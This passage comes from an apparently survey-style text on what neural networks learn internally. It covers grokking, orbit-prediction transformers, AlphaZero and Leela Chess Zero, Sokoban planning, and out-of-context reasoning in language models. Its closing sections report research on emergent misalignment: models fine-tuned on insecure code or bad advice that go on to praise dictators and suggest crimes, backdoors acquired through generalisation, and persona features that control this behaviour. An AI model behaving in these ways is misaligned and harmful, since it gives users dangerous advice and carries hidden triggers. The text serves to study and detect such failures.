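*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the insides of networks, describes grokking as a competition between two circuits (parts of a network that each carry out a task), one that memorises and one that generalises. Both can fit the training data, but the generalising circuit does so with smaller weights, so training with weight decay, a penalty that shrinks large weights, gradually favours it. This explanation correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised loses that ability when training continues on a much smaller dataset, a result consistent with the description-length argument.

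It's less clear how much generalisation depends on weight decay itself. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not generalise without weight decay or some other form of regularisation (methods that discourage overfitting). But Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their million-step run. They found that noise in training also helps, including noise from small random batches of examples, so noise may have played a similar role.

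A penalty on large weights favours a rule only when that rule needs smaller weights than the alternatives. Abudy and colleagues' experiment showed that the penalty does not favour rules in general.

The long delay is also partly specific to these tasks. *Omnigrok* (2022) reports grokking on film reviews, molecules and images of handwritten digits, but the effect was weaker and required a slightly unusual training setup.

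Language models seem to mix memorising and learning more thoroughly. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, trained 18 models, with 0.5 to 13 billion weights, on artificial languages whose grammars they had written. A model that has learned the grammar could guess much of a training string, so reproducing the string correctly doesn't prove that the model memorised it. They therefore estimated how well a model could predict each string after learning only from the others, and counted the string as memorised once the model predicted it better than that.

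By this measure, the models usually memorised some strings before they performed best on new ones. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that a model can't learn a language as well as possible without memorising some of it. Memorising some examples is therefore no evidence that a language model hasn't learned the rule behind them.

### Whether networks find the same rule

If every training run produced a different procedure, analyzing one network would reveal little about the next. That seemed to be the case in 2023, when Ziqian Zhong and colleagues reported that changing a transformer's design could change which of two methods of modular addition it learned. They called the method of adding angles the "clock". In the other method, the "pizza", the network finds the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle and uses it to work out the answer.

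McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both methods are versions of one procedure, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem implies that any whole number below 91, which is 7 × 13, can be identified from its remainders when divided by 7 and by 13. For example, several numbers below 91 leave 3 when divided by 7, and several leave 10 when divided by 13, but only the number 10 does both.

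The networks do something similar, even though a prime such as 113 can't be split up like this. Each neuron (a single unit of a layer) responds to a band of numbers that lie close together on one of the circles. Circles with different frequencies arrange the numbers differently, so a few bands together single out the correct answer. McCracken and colleagues calculated that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the networks they trained followed this pattern. The researchers could also replace the neurons with fitted sine waves without reducing accuracy, across a wide range of network designs and training settings.

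In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) then examined the original networks that Zhong's team had released. In the first layer after the numbers are combined, the supposed clock and pizza networks had almost identical activations, arranged in the same disc. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice. These two papers share many authors, so neither independently confirms the other.

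The claim that the networks share an algorithm holds only at a coarse level of description, because they differ in detail. A network that receives its two numbers side by side arranges them on a doughnut-shaped surface, and the disc is a flattened version of that surface. Some simple networks use every available frequency, while others use only a handful, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

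Even this fully worked-out rule applies only within a narrow range. The network accepts only 113 different symbols as input, so every sum held back from training was a new pairing of symbols already used in training, and researchers could not test the rule on anything else.

### Predicting orbits

Planetary motion allows a harder test, because Newton's law of gravitation can be used to answer many different questions, such as where a planet will be next week and how strongly its sun pulls on it.

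A system doesn't need the law to predict positions, though. Freeborn compares two imaginary devices that predict where Mars will appear in the sky. One stores a flexible curve fitted to past observations. The other stores the shape, orientation and period of an ellipse around the sun, and uses these to calculate where Mars will appear from Earth. Good predictions alone might not be enough to tell the two apart.

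In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tried to find out what a real network learns in this situation. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one sun and up to ten planets, and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions were very accurate, even for solar systems it had not seen. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the last position.

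Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses and could predict them well. Newton later explained these ellipses by a law that also applied to other problems. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether their network had learned Newton's law or could only predict orbits, as Kepler could.

### The inductive bias probe

They tested this with what they call an *inductive bias probe*. Unlike an ordinary probe, which examines a network's activations, it tests behaviour. The test involves giving the network a little new data and observing how it generalises. This reveals the network's inductive bias, which is the kind of pattern it tends to extend to new cases when the data leave several possible.

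The simplest version uses a walker on a row of five positions, which Vafa and colleagues call a lattice. The walker starts at position 1 and can step left, step right or stay put. The instructions "right, right, left" and "stay, right" both take it to position 2, so a network that tracks the walker's position should treat them alike.

1. The researchers define the *state* that a network ought to track, which here is the walker's position.
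2. They give every state a random label, 0 or 1, so that all sequences ending in the same position have the same label.
3. They fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 labelled examples.
4. They record the labels that this copy predicts for other sequences.
5. They repeat the process with 100 sets of random labels and compare the predictions for pairs of sequences.

Two measures summarise the comparison. Writing *m*(*x*) for the label that a fine-tuned copy predicts for sequence *x*, they are

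R-IB = P(*m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*′) | same state)

D-IB = 1 − P(*m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*′) | different states).

R-IB is high if sequences in the same state receive the same prediction, and D-IB is high if sequences in different states tend to receive different ones. Vafa and colleagues rescale both so that a perfect model scores 1 and an uninformative one scores 0. Both measures are needed because a network that predicted 1 for everything would have a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of 0.

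For orbits, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. These vary continuously, so the researchers used simple numerical functions of the state as labels instead of 0 and 1. They compared the network's predictions with those of an "oracle", a simple model that received the true state. The network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in very similar states, so its inductive bias was not towards the quantities in Newton's theory.

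### The force test

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network to predict force itself. In Newton's law,

*F* = *G m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

the force between two bodies depends on their masses, *m*₁ and *m*₂, and the distance *r* between them, while *G* is a constant. For the planets of our own solar system, they gave the network the correct force at 1 per cent of the points and asked it for the rest. Its predictions were poor.

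Next they fine-tuned the network on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. To find the law its predictions implied, they used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran the search on five samples of solar systems, which they call galaxies, and got five different formulas. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), and another was *F* ∝ sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁). Three of the five didn't involve distance. When they ran the same search on the oracle's predictions, they recovered Newton's law every time.

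Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it used a different law for each sample, but this may read too much into the formulas. Symbolic regression returns a formula even for numbers that follow no simple law, and all five samples came from the same fine-tuned network. Symbolic regression could therefore have produced five odd formulas by fitting the same irregular errors. The formulas are good evidence that the predictions don't follow Newton's law, but weaker evidence that the network contains several laws.

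The test is also demanding, because a light planet's mass has almost no effect on its path and so can't be worked out from its positions. The researchers partly allowed for this by including two correct force values from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data, since the force within one orbit changes only with distance. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it did no better.

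In a smaller experiment, three language models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, received 450 positions of a planet and the correct force at ten of them. The prompt described an orbit but did not identify the missing numbers as forces. Most of the predictions were poor, although these models could surely have stated Newton's law if asked. Newer models may do better, but the experiment shows how a system can store a law as a fact and still fail to apply it to an unlabelled problem.

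### What the Othello networks tracked

Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to the lattice and to Othello, in which the state is the arrangement of pieces on the board. They trained several network designs to predict the next move. Every network's top prediction was legal every time on the five-position lattice and more than 99 per cent of the time in Othello.

The probe scores were much less impressive. The table gives them for a transformer and an LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time. The networks "without prior training" started from random weights and saw only the small labelled datasets.

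| Network | Lattice R-IB | Lattice D-IB | Othello R-IB | Othello D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer without prior training | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer trained on moves | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM without prior training | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM trained on moves | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Training on moves helped the LSTM substantially on the lattice. In Othello, the same kind of training left the transformer's R-IB about the same and made it worse at distinguishing different boards.

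The reason seems to be that different boards can allow the same next moves, so a network that only has to predict moves doesn't need to tell them apart. The transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places but still produced a board with the correct legal moves. It had learned a general quantity that suited its task, the set of legal next moves, but the researchers were looking for the board itself.

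A network with a low probe score may still have learned something about the board. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks of the same designs to predict which colour had more pieces. The transformer already trained on moves was right 96 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for one that started from random weights. Networks with better probe scores tended to do better on such tasks, but the correlations are only suggestive because there were so few designs.

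### From Kepler to Newton

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the orbit network's failure to how its data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate symbol. The network therefore started training with no information about which intervals were close together and had to learn this from examples.

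The network never learned to represent coordinates well. Liu and colleagues examined the released network and found that the best linear readout of a coordinate from its symbols had an R² of 0.86, where 1 would mean that the readout captured all of the variation in the coordinate. Points on a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. A network needs accurate distances to compute a force that depends on distance.

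Finer intervals make the problem worse. In a simplified experiment with a single coordinate, the shortfall from a perfect R² grew roughly as

*V*^1.33 / *D*^1.15,

where *V* is the number of intervals and *D* is the amount of training data. Doubling the number of intervals multiplies the shortfall by about 2.5, while doubling the data divides it by only about 2.2.

Liu and colleagues therefore gave their transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers, but this let small errors build up, because a network predicting a long path has to use its own earlier predictions as input. Some simulated planets fell into the sun or flew away. They fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to cope with slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, these networks predicted orbits better than the best networks that used intervals, whatever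 the amount of training data.

The networks still didn't arrive at Newton's law. When a network could see the previous 100 positions, linear probes could read the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse from its activations with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with an R² of only about 0.9. Liu and colleagues call this a Keplerian model, because the network seems to fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue along it.

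They then cut the history to two positions, and the result reversed. R² rose to about 0.999 for the force and fell to about 0.9 for the ellipse. Histories of intermediate length gave intermediate results.

Two positions are enough for Newton's method because, over a short time step Δ*t*, the next position is approximately

**r**(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2**r**(*t*) − **r**(*t* − Δ*t*) + **a**(*t*) Δ*t*².

Here **r** is the planet's position measured from the sun, and **a** is its acceleration due to gravity. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends the path towards the sun. In Liu and colleagues' units, a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 has an acceleration of 1, and the time step is 0.2, so gravity shifts each new position by about 0.04. A network given only two positions has to compute this shift, which the force determines.

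A network with a long history can avoid the calculation. An ellipse with the sun at one focus has only a few adjustable numbers, so 100 positions are more than enough to determine it, and random errors in individual positions tend to cancel out. Newton's method magnifies such errors. If each of the two positions has an independent error of size σ, the straight-line part of the formula has an error of about 2.2σ. Liu and colleagues found that networks with longer histories predicted more accurately. Training rewards accurate prediction, so it would not favor Newton's method when an ellipse worked better.

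Liu and colleagues' experiment doesn't directly overturn Vafa and colleagues' result, because it sets an easier problem. Vafa and colleagues varied the masses of the suns and planets, whereas Liu and colleagues used the same sun for every orbit, so the force depended only on the planet's current position. Liu and colleagues also relied on linear probes. They did not change the force represented inside the network to see whether the predicted path would bend, or repeat the fine-tuning test to see whether the network would apply the force to a new task. They chose a history of two positions because they knew the form of Newton's equations, so they supplied part of the law themselves.

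*JEPA-Anything* (2026) reports a similar finding for another type of network, which learned from simulated positions and velocities without physical labels. The network's internal components oscillated at frequencies that closely followed Kepler's third law, in which an orbit's frequency varies as its size to the power −1.5. The fitted power was −1.4991. But any network that predicts orbits well has to match their timing, so its internal frequencies may follow the law simply because the orbits do.

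### A law of nature and a standard of quality

All these networks were trained to predict a missing or next item. Depending on the data and the design, they ended up with a memorised table, a method of rotation, a record of legal moves, an ellipse or a force. The training goal alone therefore doesn't determine whether a network learns a general rule. Accurate prediction doesn't show that it has learned one either, since the networks that fitted ellipses predicted better than the ones that represented force.

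Even a network that had fully learned Newton's law would not yet have a principle for judging solutions, because each question has only one correct answer, as in modular addition. Judging Newton's account better than Kepler's requires a further standard, such as Kuhn's criterion of scope. Liu and colleagues' networks didn't compare the two accounts; the length of the history and the training process determined which one each network learned. Evidence of a standard has to come from tasks where several answers are allowed but some are better than others, such as choosing a move in a board game.

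## How game-playing networks evaluate positions

A typical chess position allows about thirty legal moves, some of which win while others lose. Every game ends in an undisputed result, so developers can train a network to judge positions without telling it what a good position looks like.

AlphaZero, a system built by the company DeepMind, learned chess this way. It started with random weights and learned only from games against itself. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, describe its network as a function that takes a position *s* and returns two outputs:

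*f*(*s*) = (**p**, *v*).

The *value output*, *v*, estimates the result of the game on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, with 0 for a draw. If the player to move would win 60 per cent of games from a position, draw 20 per cent and lose 20 per cent, the correct value is 0.4. The *policy output*, **p**, gives a probability to each possible move.

### How search uses the two outputs

AlphaZero doesn't simply play the move with the highest probability. It runs a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which explores possible continuations one at a time. The policy output suggests which moves to explore, and the value output estimates how good the resulting positions are, so the search doesn't have to play each line to the end. At each step, the search follows the move with the highest score on a formula of roughly this form:

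*Q* + *cP*√*N* / (1 + *n*).

*Q* is the average value the search has found so far after the move, and *P* is the move's probability from the policy output. The search has tried this move *n* times and all moves from the position *N* times. *c* is a constant.

Suppose *N* is 50 and *c* is 1.5. The search has tried move A 40 times, because the policy gave it a probability of 0.6, but its average value is 0.10. The policy gave move B a probability of 0.05, and the search has tried it 5 times, with an average value of 0.50. A scores about 0.26 and B about 0.59, so the search tries B next. If B keeps its high average, it ends up with the most visits, and AlphaZero plays it even though the policy output favoured A.

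In training, AlphaZero ran 800 of these simulations before each move. Gradient descent then moved the policy output towards the search's visit counts and the value output towards the final result of the game. In the example, the policy would learn to give B a higher probability next time. The network gradually learns to produce without searching what previously took a search. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), a study of AlphaZero in the board game Hex, found that the full system with search began to pass tests of strategic concepts earlier in training than the policy output alone.

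The developers specified the goal of winning, but not what makes a position good. Whatever standard underlies the value output is therefore emergent in the sense that the developers did not supply it.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero's network

Chess players use concepts such as material (how much the remaining pieces are worth), mobility (how freely they can move) and king safety to explain why a position is good. McGrath and colleagues looked for these concepts in AlphaZero's network, which was trained without any human games. They took many of the concepts from Stockfish 8, an older chess program whose developers had written a formula for each one by hand, and added 116 of their own. They then trained probes to predict each concept from the network's activations, at every layer and at many points during a million training steps. For comparison, they trained probes on the raw board and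 on random numbers.

Stockfish's overall score for a position was hard to read from the network until after training step 16,000. From step 64,000 on, probes could predict it from the tenth layer with an R² above 0.75. Many other concepts became readable around step 32,000. Some, particularly those about pawns, never did.

McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict the value output from the concepts, using the formula

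*v* ≈ tanh(**w** · **c** + *b*).

Here **c** lists how strongly each concept favours one player, **w** gives each concept a weight, *b* is a constant, and tanh maps the total to a value between −1 and 1. When **c** contained only the numbers of pieces, the weights settled close to the values that beginners learn, in which a rook is worth about five pawns. When **c** contained six broader concepts, material began to predict the value at about step 16,000, while king safety, threats and mobility became useful at about step 32,000.

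The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik noticed a similar order in AlphaZero's play. Before seeing the other results, he studied samples of 100 games between copies of the network from different stages of training. He thought the copy from step 32,000 beat the one from step 16,000 because it understood material better, and that the main advantage of the copy from step 64,000 was its understanding of king safety.

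None of this shows that AlphaZero uses the human concepts. McGrath and colleagues say that a probe can't distinguish a concept from something correlated with it, and that concepts are hard to test separately because changing one on the board usually changes others. The probe's largest errors suggest that the match was imperfect. In all 12 of the extreme cases where the probe rated White higher than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore such captures because its search handles them, but AlphaZero's network seems to take them into account.

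### Concepts missing from human games

This kind of probe can find only concepts that researchers already have. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that human players lack.

Their method compares the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with worse lines that it also explored. If the better line follows a plan, its positions should have something in common that the positions in the worse lines lack. The method therefore looks for a list of numbers **v**, most of them zero, such that

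**v** · **z**⁺(*t*) > **v** · **z**⁻(*t*)

at each step *t*. **z**⁺(*t*) contains the network's activations in the better line, and **z**⁻(*t*) contains those in a worse one. For a plan that works by preventing something, the inequality is reversed.

Schut and colleagues then filtered the concepts for novelty and teachability. To measure novelty, they compared the network's activations on positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games. In two late layers, the activations from AlphaZero's games varied in more independent directions, and the researchers kept concepts that relied on information found only in those games. To test teachability, they trained a second network on other positions that fitted a concept, and kept the concept if this helped the second network learn to play such positions faster.

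In one example, White's queen and rooks are lined up against a weakened black king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn or piece with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to the first row and slowly regroups on the other side of the board, which is the only way to keep an advantage. Schut and colleagues describe this concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, but they warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

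Four top grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and took another test. They appeared to find more of AlphaZero's moves after the teaching. With only four players, this is weak evidence that they learned the concepts. The main text of the preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), also describes no control group. Practice with the test may have raised the players' scores. They may also have learned a simpler lesson, such as "if the natural move is an attack, look for a quiet one", without grasping the concept. A control group that studied AlphaZero's moves from unrelated positions would help separate these explanations.

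The filter also measures novelty against what people have played, so it could count an idea as new even if grandmasters understand it but rarely use it. Schut and colleagues report that many of the discovered concepts combine familiar ones in unusual ways. If so, AlphaZero's advantage may come partly from judging when a concept matters, much as scientists in Kuhn's account share criteria but weigh them differently.

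### Looking ahead

A network could choose a good move by recognising a familiar pattern or by working out what will happen next. AlphaZero's search looks ahead, but its network might also do so within a single pass through its layers.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) investigated this in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Leela is among the strongest chess programs, and *Chessformer* (2026) reports that versions with a newer network have beaten Stockfish in elite computer tournaments. Jenner and colleagues studied an earlier network with 109 million weights and switched off Leela's search.

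In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, where Black has to capture it with a pawn. White's rook then moves to h4 and gives checkmate. The knight move makes sense only because of the rook move, so a network that looks ahead should contain information about h4 before it moves the knight.

The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version of it did not. In each one, they made a small change to the board that altered Leela's choice but had little effect on the weaker network. They then copied activations from the changed board into Leela's calculation for the original board, one square at a time. Copying them in a late layer for the square where the third move would land lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, equivalent to a drop in probability from 50 to 13 per cent. The most influential of the other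 squares, excluding the one where the first move lands and the one the researchers had changed, lowered the log-odds by only 0.55 on average.

A transformer moves information between squares by a mechanism called attention. Jenner and colleagues found that one part of this mechanism often carried information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. In that part, they set just one of the network's roughly 1.5 million attention values to zero. This lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent. A probe could also predict the third move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

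The interventions changed Leela's choice in the expected way, which is good reason to think that it looks ahead in some positions. But Jenner and colleagues selected positions where look-ahead was likely, so their results don't show how often Leela relies on it. They also tested only one line of play per puzzle. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later found signs that Leela processes positions up to seven moves ahead and considers alternative lines, although this varied greatly between positions.

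A player that looks ahead still needs a standard of quality to judge the position a move leads to. That judgement is easy in a puzzle that ends in checkmate, but in most positions the search stops long before the game is decided.

### Solutions that the network finds and drops

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found that Leela sometimes computes the right move but plays another. They passed the activations from each layer directly to the policy output, skipping the remaining layers, to see which move Leela would have chosen if it had stopped there. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer favoured the winning move but the final output did not, and called them "forgotten puzzles".

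In 87.3 per cent of these puzzles, the winning line temporarily gave up material, but Leela usually played a quiet move instead. The signs of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found were still present, and a probe could predict the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy. However, the later layers increasingly favoured moves that protected Leela's own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

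Sandmann and colleagues tested whether this preference for safety explained the forgotten puzzles by changing Leela's activations so that it gave less weight to threats. Leela then solved 71.7 per cent of them. On a separate set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles, the same kind of change raised its success rate from 88.6 to about 92.4 per cent. But Leela also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so part of the improvement may come simply from more aggressive play, which chess puzzles tend to reward.

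The forgotten puzzles are natural conflict cases, because safety is a good heuristic in most games but favours the wrong move in these positions. Based on the published percentages, about 450 of the 10,000 ordinary puzzles were forgotten. Among puzzles that at least one layer solved, Leela's final output got about 10 per cent wrong when the solution required a sacrifice and about 3 per cent wrong when it didn't. The heuristic therefore affects Leela's choices but usually doesn't determine them.

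In 97 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, Leela's value output gave a higher chance of winning to the position after the correct move than to the position after the move its policy output chose. A network's value output can therefore favour a better move than the one the network plays.

The training objective doesn't explain the error. When Sandmann and colleagues tested these puzzles with the search used to train Leela, the correct move received 93.1 per cent of the visits on average. Training would therefore have taught Leela the right move if such positions had come up, but they probably never did. With enough search, the complete program also finds many of the moves that the network drops.

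### Plans in Sokoban

The puzzle game Sokoban shows more clearly how a network can plan. The player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied a recurrent network, which applies the same weights at each step. They found an internal plan that predicted the network's actions about 50 steps in advance and influenced them.

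The network's plan became longer and better over the first few steps. At the start of some puzzles, the network walked in circles, which gave it more time to compute before it pushed a box. Training had rewarded this behavior. This supports the idea that how much search a network learns depends on how much computation it can use. The researchers also extended the network to puzzles much larger than those in its training, and its plans still worked.

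*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) then explained part of the method. The network has a separate internal map for each direction, and a high number at a square means that a box there will go in that map's direction. Small sets of weights extend a path forwards from each box and backwards from each goal, and negative numbers at obstacles block the path.

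This description is much shorter than a list of warehouse layouts and the right moves for each. It can be this short partly because the network applies the same weights at every square, so a rule that it learns in one corner automatically works in another. Sandmann and colleagues also cite work by Thomas Bush and colleagues (2025) as evidence that a Sokoban network's plans affect its behaviour.

### One standard or thousands of patterns

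Chess has an exact standard of quality, and it takes only a few lines to write down. A position's true value is −1 if the player to move is checkmated and 0 if the game is drawn. For any other position it is

*V*(*s*) = max(−*V*(*s*′)),

where *s*′ ranges over the positions that the player can reach in one move. The minus sign appears because a good position for the opponent is a bad one for the player. A program could apply this formula to every position in principle, but there are far too many continuations for any computer to finish.

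A network with a fixed number of layers therefore has to approximate. It could use a few general quantities, many patterns that each cover a particular kind of position, or a mixture of both. The single value it outputs doesn't show which it uses, because any method of evaluation, however complicated, can produce one number.

Some evidence suggests that these networks rely more on patterns than on general standards. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) describes a network with 270 million weights that plays standard chess without search at a rating of about 2750, which is grandmaster level. Its play falls towards amateur level in Chess960, which has the same pieces and goal but shuffles the back row at the start. King safety and mobility matter in both games, so a network that judged positions mainly by general standards should lose less strength. However,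 this network learned from Stockfish's evaluations rather than from self-play, so AlphaZero and Leela might do better.

The studies also meet different parts of the four tests for a principle.

| Study | Unlike cases | Conflict cases | Compact description | Control over behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McGrath and colleagues | New chess positions | Not shown | Partly, from a few human concepts | Not shown |
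| Schut and colleagues | New chess positions | Not shown | Partly, one list of numbers per concept | Only indirectly, by teaching others |
| Jenner and colleagues | New chess puzzles | Partly, in puzzles that a weaker network fails | Partly | Yes |
| Sandmann and colleagues | New chess puzzles | Yes, but a heuristic sometimes wins | Not shown | Yes |
| Taufeeque and colleagues | Larger Sokoban puzzles | Not shown | Partly, a method for extending paths | Yes |

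The most complete results concern how these networks plan. Evidence about their standards for judging positions comes mostly from probes. Leela's behaviour fits the view that look-ahead and general preferences, such as safety, both affect its choice of move and sometimes favour different moves.

None of the studies tests transfer between games. DeepMind used the same training method for chess, Go and shogi, but a network trained on chess can't take a Go board as input, so it can have learned at most a principle of good chess.

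### What winning leaves undecided

Training to win also teaches nothing about differences that don't affect the result. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times and examined how each network replied to a popular opening, the Ruy Lopez. Two gave about 90 per cent probability to bringing out a knight, and the other two gave almost as much to a pawn move. Chess theory regards the replies as about equally good, so the networks' preferences seem to have come from chance in training. A human player might choose by another standard, such as which reply leads to a more interesting game.

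In Hex, players try to connect opposite sides of a board, and some moves provably can't affect who wins. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* found that a fully trained AlphaZero still played such moves in 25 per cent of the relevant tests. A player can waste a move and still win, but people who value economy would call the game less well played.

Explanations, proofs and research ideas often have no equivalent of winning. AlphaZero could play millions of games and learn the result of each, but nobody can supply millions of reliable judgments of research ideas. Developers have to train on a substitute, such as which of two answers people preferred. If AlphaZero overrates a kind of position, it loses games from it, and training lowers the estimate. But if the people comparing answers overrate long ones, training on their preferences will teach the network to overrate them too.

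## Whether narrow training teaches a general principle

People who train a language model on their preferences show it which answers they like but rarely state what makes those answers better. Any list of examples fits more than one standard. To find out which standard a model learns, researchers fine-tune it on a narrow set of examples that follow a principle without mentioning it, then ask it questions of a quite different kind. If those answers change too, the model has learned something broader than the examples. Any fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour a little, so researchers also train a second copy, for comparison, on similar-looking examples that don't follow the principle.

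### Working out a hidden fact

*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) used this design on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two older OpenAI models. In one task, the researchers invented a place called City 50337 and fine-tuned the model on its distances and directions from real cities, such as 16,900 km from Sydney. The distances and directions matched Paris, but no training example named Paris as the answer. The researchers also left out every city within 2,000 km of Paris, so the model couldn't simply learn which cities were nearby.

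When asked which real city a label such as City 50337 stood for, GPT-3.5 answered correctly 56 per cent of the time, averaged over five hidden cities. It could often pick out the local food as well. Treutlein and colleagues call this *inductive out-of-context reasoning*, inductive because the model draws on many examples and out-of-context because none of them is in the prompt. Putting up to 200 of the examples in the prompt worked worse than fine-tuning, so the model probably worked out the city during training rather than recalling the distances and calculating from them when asked.

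In another task, the model saw only the inputs and outputs of 19 arithmetic functions with meaningless six-letter names. It could then write correct definitions of most of the simple ones and work out their inputs from their outputs. It did much worse when the examples came from an unlabelled mixture of two functions, although it still identified the two functions more accurately than the baseline.

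The single word "Paris" summarises about 5,000 distances, which is the kind of compression expected from the description-length argument. But the summary is short only for a model that has already learned where Paris is. The question also has one correct answer, so this is an unusual case of fact integration rather than a judgement of quality.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, on about 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. Models trained this way began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in reply to questions that had nothing to do with code (Nadaf, 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*). Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*. GPT-4o gave such answers 20 per cent of the time on eight questions that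 the team selected after seeing which ones produced interesting behaviour. The rate was 6 per cent on 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance, which is the fairer estimate because those questions weren't chosen for their results.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear in two controls, training on secure code and training on insecure code that the request described as educational. The insecure code was nearly the same whether or not the request gave a reason for it, so the stated intent seems to have made the difference. A model that had learned only to write flawed code should have changed equally in both cases.

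Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect with wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Correct advice on the same subjects did not cause it. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its first suggestion was to rob a bank.

The models might have been copying the tone of these bad answers, which another model had written. To test this, Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. o3-mini wrote its own answers and received only a score, which was higher for inaccurate answers. It also became misaligned, so a model can become misaligned without malicious text to imitate.

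The effect is less general than these results suggest. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 models with publicly available weights on insecure code, and subtracted the misalignment that secure code produced. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned in both training runs, and three more did so in one. Smaller models do become misaligned after training on bad advice, however. On average, the models had learned 93 per cent of the coding task at the last point before misalignment appeared, so they evidently didn't need a broader standard to write insecure code.

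The role of intent is also uncertain. Nadaf repeated the comparison between insecure and educational code on a model with 14 billion weights. The first step of training on insecure code pushed the model slightly further towards misaligned answers than the first step on the educational version. After 375 steps, however, copies trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 per cent for copies trained on the educational version. The evidence that intent affects behaviour therefore comes mainly from Betley and colleagues' larger models.

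*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025) extends the finding to training data in which no single example is objectionable. It reports that narrow fine-tuning on such data can still change a model's behaviour in unrelated contexts. It also describes models acquiring *backdoors* (hidden triggers for some behaviour) by generalising rather than by memorising examples of the trigger.

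### Personas

The same sort of character might write insecure code, give bad medical advice and praise dictators, though these subjects have little in common. A model learns about many sorts of character during *pretraining*, its initial training on huge amounts of text. Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the model's representation of such a character, or *persona*, because a stronger representation makes those answers more likely. The persona's other behaviors then become more likely too.

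They looked for personas with a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks a model's activations down into a few active features from a long list of possible ones, here 2.1 million. They found the features whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on bad answers, then added them to GPT-4o's activations one at a time. The feature with the strongest effect is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. Several of the other influential features were related to sarcasm.

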